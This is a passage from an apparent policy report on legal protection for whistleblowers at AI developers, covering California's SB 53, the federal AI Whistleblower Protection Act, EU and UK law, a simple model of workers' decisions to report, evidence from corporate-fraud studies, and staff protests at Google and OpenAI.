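It was also unclear at first how many companies the act covered, because developers don't have to disclose how much computing power they use. In late January, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI as the only large one. But Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with the act, so the act probably covered more companies than were publicly known.

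Serious complaints arose despite these channels. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a September report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings that model tests were poorly supervised, in order to keep releases on schedule. The summary does not describe how employees raised the warnings, so it does not prove that the statutory channel failed. It does suggest that, in OpenAI's first nine months under the act, a right to speak up did not guarantee that executives would take warnings seriously.

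### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one sector at a time, beginning with industries such as nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

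The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power, revenue or number of deaths. Workers could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

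The bill's wording about danger refers to the company's response. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability and tells a regulator the same afternoon, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. The researcher would be in a stronger position after raising the problem internally and getting a poor answer, or after learning that managers had approved the release with no new safeguards. The bill does not require internal reporting first, but this wording may encourage it.

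Workers could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a congressional committee. They could also tell a supervisor or someone else at their employer with power to deal with the problem. The list again omits journalists and outside evaluators, and apparently also the customers of staffing firms. A rater employed by GlobalLogic would be protected for telling GlobalLogic or Congress about a fault in Gemini, but the text doesn't clearly protect a report made directly to Google.

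Trade secrets could cause another difficulty, because the bill protects a "lawful act" and the federal exception for revealing trade secrets to officials covers only suspected violations of law. A researcher reporting a danger that breaks no law might therefore have to describe it without revealing the model's design, unless Congress also extended that exception.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The normal limit for suing would be six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. The burdens of proof would be the same as in California. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a case under a financial law that uses those burdens, the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower does not have to prove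 the employer meant to retaliate.

A worker who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. A researcher with a $300,000 salary who was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in back pay before interest. An employer couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration first.

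#### An unfinished bill

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

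Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass his own bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September. Any senator can block a bill under that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. Legal 500 does not identify who objected, but the bill was still pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

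On 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach to the defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Grassley's would have to be reintroduced if neither route succeeded by then. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The bill has had sponsors from both parties, so the change of control doesn't obviously harm its chances, but it has not yet come to a vote.

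### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. This omission matters less than it would have in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can qualify as such a danger.

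Illinois also has a general law that protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity, even if lawful, poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An AI engineer in Chicago can rely on it without a frontier AI law. Neither state's law offers much protection to an AI engineer in San Francisco.

### European Union and United Kingdom

Directive (EU) 2019/1937 sets minimum standards for whistleblower protection, which each member state has put into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, staff of suppliers, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of a report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, an omission LawAI considers important in the San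 Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that technically comply with a rule but defeat its purpose. The AI Act expands what can count as a breach by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of control. A worker who thinks a release leaves such a risk largely unaddressed may therefore have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The directive would not protect reports of dangers that neither the AI Act nor any other EU law covers.

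People can report within the company or go straight to an authority. Internal channels must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. California's laws and the federal bill offer no comparable route to the press.

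The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can send encrypted, anonymous reports in any official EU language and read replies through a secure inbox. For the first eight months, people could use the tool to report a breach of the AI Act, but the EU whistleblower directive protected them only if the report also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety. The tool also doesn't extend European employment law to other countries, so an engineer in California may be able to send a report through it but would normally have to rely on American law if the employer retaliated.

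British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual", even if no one has broken a law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A contract can't remove the protection.

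Deciding whom to tell is harder. Workers can go to their employer, or to a body on a government list if the danger is within its remit. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so a researcher worried about biological weapons would have to work out which listed body was responsible. Disclosures to the press must meet tighter conditions, including being reasonable in the circumstances.

### The "adult mode" dismissal

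Weeks before her dismissal in January 2026, a senior OpenAI executive opposed the launch of "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues, relying on The Wall Street Journal, report that OpenAI denies any link between her opposition and her dismissal, and accuses her of discriminating against a male employee, which she disputes. Neither her account nor OpenAI's is proven.

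Timing looks like strong evidence of retaliation, but it depends on how often someone objects. If an executive whose job includes safety raises a serious concern every month, any dismissal will come within weeks of one. Three other facts would tell an outsider more:

- whether the discrimination complaint came before or after her objection
- whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about the objection, or had been arguing with her over it
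- how OpenAI treated other senior employees accused of similar conduct

Even these might not settle the matter. A manager can use a sincere complaint as an excuse, and both the complaint and the objection may have influenced the decision. The law therefore needs a rule for cases where a court remains unsure.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an objection contributed to a person's dismissal and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed the person anyway. Both can be true, because the objection could have made an already likely dismissal a little easier. Courts don't calculate this way, but the example shows how much the burden of proof matters.

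| Rule | Who must prove what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California's laws and S.1792 | The worker: that the report contributed. The company: by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | The worker wins, because 65% is not clear and convincing |
| A rule with the whole burden on the worker | The worker: that the dismissal would not have happened without the report | The worker loses, because that is only 35% likely |
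| EU directive | The worker: that a report and a later dismissal took place. The company: that it had justified grounds | Depends on the proof that national courts require from the company |
| UK unfair dismissal law | The report must be the only or main reason. With under two years' service, the employee normally has to prove it | The worker loses if the discrimination complaint was the main reason |

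The California and federal rules are generous to workers because a manager who wants to punish someone rarely writes it down, and the company controls the emails, personnel files and witnesses. But a company may sometimes have to pay an employee it would have dismissed anyway for legitimate reasons, because it can't prove this convincingly enough.

These questions would matter to the executive only if a law covered her report. Sexual conversations between a chatbot and its users, even children who got past an age check, do not fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 could protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a child-protection law. S.1792 was not in force, but it might have covered her report if the company had failed to address a substantial and specific danger to children.

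### Four people and one release

In this invented case, a developer is about to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The developer has followed its safety framework, told the public the truth and broken no American or British law. Four people separately warn a public authority recognised by the relevant law, and the company finds out. In each column, the person works where that column's law applies.

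| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S.1792, if it passed | EU directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | No, since nothing illegal has happened | Yes, with reasonable cause to expect harm above the threshold | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Yes, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Yes, if the authority is the right one |
| Product engineer | No | Probably not, unless the job includes managing such risks | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
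| Contracted red-teamer | No, and contractors are not covered anyway | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on the working arrangement |
| Former employee | No | Unclear, because the definition mentions only employees | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, since tribunals have protected reports made after a job ended |

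A former employee has no job to lose, but the company could still withhold shares, give a bad reference or sue. S.1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which should cover at least some of these actions. The SEC's rule against agreements that obstruct reports would help only if the former employee had a securities violation to report.

The California answers would change if the developer had published a false statement about the biological tests. The researcher and the engineer could then both use section 1102.5 to report a breach of SB 53. An engineer in San Francisco who wants to warn the state about a dangerous model may therefore do better to look for a misleading sentence in the company's published safety documents than to try to prove that the model is dangerous.

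That change would not help the contracted red-teamer, who may know the most about the model's answers. She could give her results to the safety researcher, who could then make a protected report. But if the researcher decided not to report them, neither California law would clearly protect the red-teamer for sending the results to the attorney general herself.

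## How protection changes what is reported and decided

Workers with strong legal protection may still keep quiet if they expect nobody to act on their reports. Most of the evidence on what makes people speak up comes from studies of corporate fraud, where researchers have thousands of court files to examine. AI developers have published almost nothing comparable.

### A simple model of the decision to report

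Suppose a worker reports a danger if p × B is greater than q × C. Here p is the chance that the report changes the decision, B is the value the worker puts on that change, q is the chance of retaliation, and C is the harm retaliation would do to the worker.

Suppose a researcher would give up $500,000 to see a dangerous release delayed, and retaliation would cost her $2 million, mostly in shares. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her report would change the decision and a 5% chance that the company would retaliate. On average, reporting is worth $50,000 to her and costs her $100,000, so she says nothing. If a new rule obliges managers to answer her objection before the release, she might put the chance of changing the decision at 30%. Reporting is then worth $150,000 to her, so she reports, although her risk of retaliation is the same.

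| What the company or the law offers her | p | q | C | p × B | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.05 | $2 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| A written answer before the release | 0.3 | 0.05 | $2 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | Report |
| An anonymous channel | 0.1 | 0.02 | $2 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | Report |
| A legal claim that recovers most of her losses | 0.1 | 0.05 | $800,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Report |
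| An anonymous channel that managers ignore | 0.01 | 0.02 | $2 million | $5,000 | $40,000 | Silence |

Protection lowers q and C, and participation raises p, but the two can conflict. Anonymous reports are harder to follow up, so anonymity may lower p as well as q. A worker who objects openly in a release meeting has a better chance of changing the decision, but everyone there knows who objected.

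B is the value of the change to the worker, not to the public. From her own point of view, the researcher could sensibly decide to keep quiet about a release that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

The model leaves out doubt, which is easy to add. If the researcher is only 60% sure that the danger is real, a report with a 30% chance of success is worth $90,000 to her instead of $150,000, and she again stays silent. Loyalty and colleagues' opinions are harder to quantify. She may not want to embarrass a manager she likes, or may fear that her team will blame her for a missed launch. If five people saw the same test result, each may wait for another to report it.

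Some people also report when p is close to zero, because they would be ashamed to stay silent. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 26 of their 30 cases from other industries. Social pressure had held people back in at least 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13 and the expectation that nobody would act in 12. Only two people worried about harming their organisation. But everyone in the sample eventually spoke up, so the sample can't show how many others stayed silent out of loyalty.

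### Silence at work

Interviews with ordinary employees also suggest that p matters about as much as q. In a 2003 study of employee silence, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people in several industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. People often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and they mentioned futility about as often as punishment. The sample was small, and people may misremember their reasons.

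A law against retaliation can't do much to stop colleagues from being irritated with someone who raises a concern. Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a shared belief that people can take risks such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at an American manufacturer, she found that teams with more of it were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. This is a correlation, and discussing errors successfully may also make teams feel safer.

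In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson expected well-led teams of nurses to make fewer medication errors, but their units recorded more. The most likely explanation was that nurses on those teams were more willing to report errors, so the units with the most recorded errors may have been among the safest.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones and read roughly 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, the US financial regulator. Employees had an advantage over outsiders because they learned about a fraud through their normal work and didn't have to look for it.

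Those percentages cover only frauds that became public, so they don't measure how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing. They also credit only whoever started the chain of events that led to the fraud's exposure. For Enron, that was a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. An employee who secretly tipped off a journalist could go uncounted.

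Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These lawsuits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others, though healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that the protection against retaliation that Congress added in 2002 had any effect, but with so few employee cases, they could easily have missed a small effect.

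Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used a better method to isolate the effect of money. They studied 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. In that period, three regional appeals courts made rulings that raised the likely payouts in their areas. One ruling let claimants recover more than they had asked for in their original complaint. The researchers compared the change in each area with the change elsewhere, where the rules stayed the same.

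Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits after the rulings. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. It also joined more of the cases, and more of them settled. If the money had mainly attracted worthless claims, officials would probably have dropped them sooner. Lawsuits that the department started itself changed much less, which suggests whistleblowers caused most of the increase.

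The court files also contain accounts from 897 employees who had reported the problem inside the company before suing. In 60% of cases, they said the company had ignored them, and in only 6% that it had opened an investigation. The company had dismissed the employee in 37% of cases and had not retaliated in about 20%. These are the claimants' own accounts. People whose employer fixed the problem had little reason to sue, so the figures describe cases where internal reporting failed and can't show how often that happens.

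Whistleblowers' incomes after reporting were about 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues. But Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood. This method would show no loss for someone who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house, and it would also miss an AI researcher's forfeited shares.

#### Reports that stay inside the company

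Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies that received more internal reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in them. They analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic uses for its anonymous channel.

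*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same researchers, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. The heavier users had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

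A good internal channel may have prevented some of those lawsuits by alerting managers to problems while they were still cheap to fix. But the explanation may instead be that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. The researchers found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less, which fits that explanation too.

More than half of the two million reports were about personnel matters such as harassment. About 8% concerned workplace safety, and none of the named categories covered dangerous products. An AI developer could therefore receive many reports through its channel but almost none about its models.

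### Two figures that campaigners cite

According to AIWI, which attributes both figures to the SEC, 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 went to their company first, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC, but it covers fewer people than AIWI's wording suggests. The original passage, quoted in National Law Review, concerns people who received a reward in the 2021 financial year. About 60% of them were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those insiders had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. The SEC rewarded 108 people that year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022). The figure therefore describes roughly 49 people, some of whom may have told nobody at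 the company.

These 49 were also unusually successful. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips and rewarded 47 people. The 75% figure doesn't show whether the thousands of people whose tips earned no award went to their employer first. It also partly reflects the SEC's own advice, which encourages employees to approach their employer first.

The 95% figure probably comes from a study by lawyers for whistleblowers, not from the SEC. The closest match is *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, which reports that over 90% of retaliation cases under two American financial laws over eight years involved people who had reported internally. It gives no exact figure there, so the match is not certain. Stephen Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers and chairs the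 board of the National Whistleblower Center.

Kohn and his co-authors conclude that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation. The percentage of retaliation cases that involve internal reporters can't support that alone, because it also depends on how many people report internally. If 900 whistleblowers go to their company first, 100 go straight to a regulator, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation, then 90 of the 100 cases involve internal reporters. If the risk is one in a hundred instead, nine of the ten cases do. The percentage is 90 both times, although the risk is the same for both groups.

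To compare the two routes, we need to know how many people used each. An older study by the National Whistleblower Center found that 89.7% of employees who sued under the False Claims Act had reported internally first. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, and they account for 95% of retaliation cases, their risk of retaliation would be about twice that of other whistleblowers. If only 75% report internally first, their risk would be about six times as high. These are relative risks, so the risk itself could still be small.

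Internal reporting may well be riskier than reporting to the government. Kohn and colleagues suggest that anonymity has reduced retaliation against people who report to the government. Legal rules also affect which cases there are to count. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that one of the two laws in the study protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

A worker who mistook the 95% for her own risk would almost never report anything. In the model, with a 30% chance of success and $2 million at stake, she would report only if she valued the change at more than $6.3 million.

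### The named AI cases

AIWI says that some change at the company followed in all six of its named cases, which come from AI and other technology companies.

| Person and employer | Concern | Change that AIWI links to the case | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Exit contracts that forbade criticism | Public scrutiny and new bills on whistleblowing | The change concerned contracts and laws, not a model |
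| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew its products caused harm and hid it | EU and UK laws on online services | Governments made the clearest changes |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Other employees had protested too |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, after an accident he helped prevent | A recall of 2 million vehicles | AIWI says only that his reports contributed |
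| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from Copilot Designer | Updated safety features | The product stayed on the market |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Managers blocked her research on AI risks | A new responsible AI unit | Google made the change after she had been pushed out |

Six successes out of six are weak evidence of how often reporting works. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases from public sources and published 22, of which these six have named whistleblowers. People usually become well known as whistleblowers because something happened after they spoke. Suppose 60 people reported dangers, six of them changed something and journalists wrote only about those six. The success rate in published cases would be 100%, even though the true rate was 10%, the same as in the model's example of a researcher who stays silent.

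AIWI also counts very different things as change. If it counted only safety decisions that changed before they were final, Poulson's case would come closest, because Google stopped the project before launch. But the project was a search engine, and Poulson had already resigned. None of the six cases clearly shows a frontier developer changing a model before release because of what a worker reported.

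The cases are more useful for showing what workers can lose by speaking up. Krupski won both of his court cases and received about £10,000, but he still had no job when AIWI published his account, so winning made up for only part of what he had lost.

The other 16 cases come from insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. That may be true, but a search of press reports finds only people who went to the press, so it would miss workers whose companies fixed the problem quietly.

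### Side effects

Protection also affects how managers behave, sometimes for the better. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who found that laws offering rewards and protection can help deter fraud. A manager who expects somebody to report a skipped test may run the test instead. Counts of reports would miss this benefit because there would be nothing to report. Other managers may respond by making problems harder to report.

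#### False and trivial reports

An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a complaint so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. Stubben and Welch list this among the reasons managers may dislike reporting systems. Fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits studied by Dey and her co-authors ended in a settlement, so many of the rest probably lacked merit or good evidence.

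Sorting reports takes a lot of work. The SEC receives almost 25,000 tips a year, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to handle them, which would be about 500 to 830 tips per person. An office for AI reports might receive far fewer, but it would need people who understand the tests well enough to tell a real danger from a faulty measurement.

#### Leaks

Workers who know that the law protects some disclosures may become more willing to make unprotected ones. They may also become less willing, because people with a channel they trust have less need to call a journalist. There don't seem to be any studies showing which effect is larger at AI developers.

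Attempts to find leakers can frighten people who have leaked nothing. According to a February 2026 press report summarised by AIWI, OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and compared news stories with internal records to find out who had seen the leaked information. A worker preparing a lawful report to a regulator could also come under suspicion, because she may open the same documents as a leaker. The dismissals of October 2026 may have had a similar effect, if Korbak is right that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

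#### Fewer written records

The fear that a court might read written dissents also applies to reporting systems and could affect how test results are recorded. A manager might ask a researcher to describe a failed run by phone, or tell her to leave it out of the minutes until someone has explained it. The next tester then can't see why the company accepted the fault, and the researcher has less evidence if she later reports it.

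Requiring developers to keep certain records would make this harder. If a safety framework requires a written result for every test, a missing document is itself a breach that a worker can report.

#### Safety staff who no longer hear about problems

A company can also receive fewer reports if it lets fewer people see the evidence. Executives who regard every safety researcher as a possible whistleblower may discuss a bad result without them, and workers can't report a result they never see, however low q is. A law that protects only safety staff, as part of California's does, could make this worse, because the people with the strongest protection are also the easiest to leave out of a meeting.

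It would be difficult to prove that protection had caused such exclusion. Anthropic now gives fewer of its staff the full version of its Risk Reports, but there is no evidence that whistleblower laws contributed to this change. Studies of reporting can't establish the cause either, because they count only the reports people made and miss those that people knew too little to make.

### Paying whistleblowers

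In March 2026, Beri and Baker proposed a government office that would pay AI whistleblowers for useful information, whether or not their employers had retaliated. The federal bill before Congress would compensate workers who suffer retaliation.

A worker would send the office a tip through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and staff would sort and investigate it. If the government then penalised the company, the worker would receive a share of the penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI unless the penalties are very high. They argue that AI workers risk lucrative careers and could lose friends as well as jobs because their community is small. The reward would have to be smaller than the penalty, or a company and a worker could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

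The office would also advise people who weren't sure whether they had seen a violation. It could arrange witness protection for anyone who faced threats of violence, and visas for informants abroad. It could help enforce export controls on AI chips as well as domestic AI rules, since chip smuggling is hard to detect without an insider.

A reward adds a third term to the model, so that a worker reports if p × B + r × R is greater than q × C, where R is the payment and r is the chance of receiving it. For the researcher in the first example, p × B was $50,000 less than q × C. The maximum penalty for most breaches of California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 30% would be $300,000. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a penalty, the reward is worth $30,000 to her and she still keeps quiet. At the same odds, the penalty would have to be about $1.7 million for her to report.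 Beri and Baker accept that the scheme would need high penalties.

#### Objections to rewards

If rewards are based on penalties, a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law gets no payment, because there is no penalty. This matters more in AI than in financial fraud, where the conduct people report is usually illegal.

Some critics expect many false tips, but Beri and Baker answer that the number matters less than how many lead to a penalty. If innocent companies were often penalised, they would have less reason to obey the law. Evidence from the False Claims Act is also fairly reassuring, since larger payouts led to more settlements as well as more lawsuits. But those claimants were alleging fraud, which could be checked against invoices and contracts. An accusation that a company tested a model badly may be harder to verify.

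Money might also replace people's moral reasons for reporting. Experiments on this have had conflicting results, according to a review that Beri and Baker cite. Financial motives appeared in eight of Beri and Baker's own 30 cases, and only one person may have acted for money alone.

Companies worry that staff will save valuable information for the government instead of raising it at work. Dey and colleagues found no such shift after the court rulings, and their estimate makes a fall in internal reporting of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Stubben and Welch, however, found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after Congress introduced the SEC's rewards in 2010, though this could also happen if other complaints grew faster. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng suggesting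 that oversized payouts can discourage internal communication and delay a fix.

Rewards are also slow. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers who received money waited four years on average after filing. Most cases stay secret for about two years while the government investigates, and a court can dismiss a case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly. An AI office might work faster, but a payment that depends on a penalty will usually come long after the release. The average expected reward in the study was about $140,000, assuming an 18.5% chance of a settlement. That is nearly three years' pay for a typical American employee but a small part of what an AI researcher may have in shares.

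It is also unclear whether safety staff should qualify for rewards. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors might receive less because finding violations is already their job. The same argument could exclude an AI developer's safety researchers, who often have the best information. If they did qualify for the full reward, colleagues might wonder whether each awkward question they asked was part of a claim, and managers would have another reason not to invite them to meetings.

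A public fund could avoid some of these problems by covering lost income and legal costs once an official found a report credible, even if no penalty followed. It would lower C for people who report dangers that break no law, without making anyone rich. But it would need money from taxpayers or a levy on developers, and it would not raise p.

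## Acting together, refusing work and resigning

Workers who act together can sometimes change a decision that one person's report would not, because managers find it harder to ignore or fire several hundred people than one. Staff at AI developers have signed open letters, tried to form a union, asked for the right to refuse certain work, and resigned publicly.

| Means | What workers ask for | What it costs them | What followed |
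|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | A particular decision or a new policy | Usually little, though their names stay on record | Google gave up a military contract in 2018 but signed a new deal in 2026 despite another letter |
| Union | A lasting right to negotiate | Months of organising and a risk of backlash | Google declined to recognise the unions at DeepMind, and they applied to a state body |
| Refusal of work | Permission to stay out of a task | Possibly pay, promotion or the job | DeepMind staff have asked for this right |
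| Public resignation | Attention, and often new laws | Salary, future shares and inside knowledge | Members of Congress responded to Jacob Coxon's warning within a day |

A change that follows a protest may have had another cause. The protest is more likely to have caused it if the change matches what workers demanded, if managers cited the protest as a reason, or if the same demand had failed without a protest. It is less likely to have done so if something else, such as a serious incident, was already pushing managers toward the change.

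### Google's staff and military work

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked him to cancel Google's contract and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people signed the letter and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

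The letter was probably a major cause, because both changes were close to what the signatories had asked for. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, also reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and reports suggest it has used the system for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the pledge in February 2025.

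In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including about 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to reject all classified military work. Google went ahead with a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

Fewer people signed than in 2018, but the company also had more to lose by refusing. Anthropic had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted comparable contracts. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had tried to stop officials from playing the companies off against each other. In a joint letter, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*,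 they argued that the strategy worked only if nobody knew where the others stood, but both companies made deals.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within five days, under a mostly new board.

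The letter almost certainly helped, since the board would otherwise have been left with hardly any staff. But investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same result, and the threat to leave was credible only because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs.

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell their units at a valuation of about $86 billion. Suppose an employee had units worth $2 million and thought they had a 50% chance of becoming worthless without Altman but a 10% chance with him. His return would have been worth $800,000 to her on average. She may also have sincerely believed that he was better for the mission, but the money gave her a strong reason to want to believe it.

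Money alone does not explain why over 90% of the staff signed, because one more signature hardly changed the odds that the threat would work. But signing demanded little of each employee, and colleagues, as well as Altman if he returned, could easily have identified the few who held out. Hirschman expected loyalty to delay exit, but at OpenAI loyalty to Altman and to colleagues made a threat of mass exit possible.

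Accounts also differ on whether safety was involved. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The staff could not have settled this in November 2023, because the board never gave them a concrete example of what Altman had done.

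OpenAI's board has the formal power to reverse a release decision, but in 2023 its staff effectively had a veto over the board. Employees about to sell shares could use that veto again if directors blocked the release of a profitable model. The board would be in a stronger position if it gave staff specific reasons on the first day and guaranteed that a planned share sale would go ahead whoever won the dispute. A secret ballot would also show how many employees privately agreed with a staff letter.

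### Pacing the Frontier

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked much less of their employers. They wrote that automated AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world lacked tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down.

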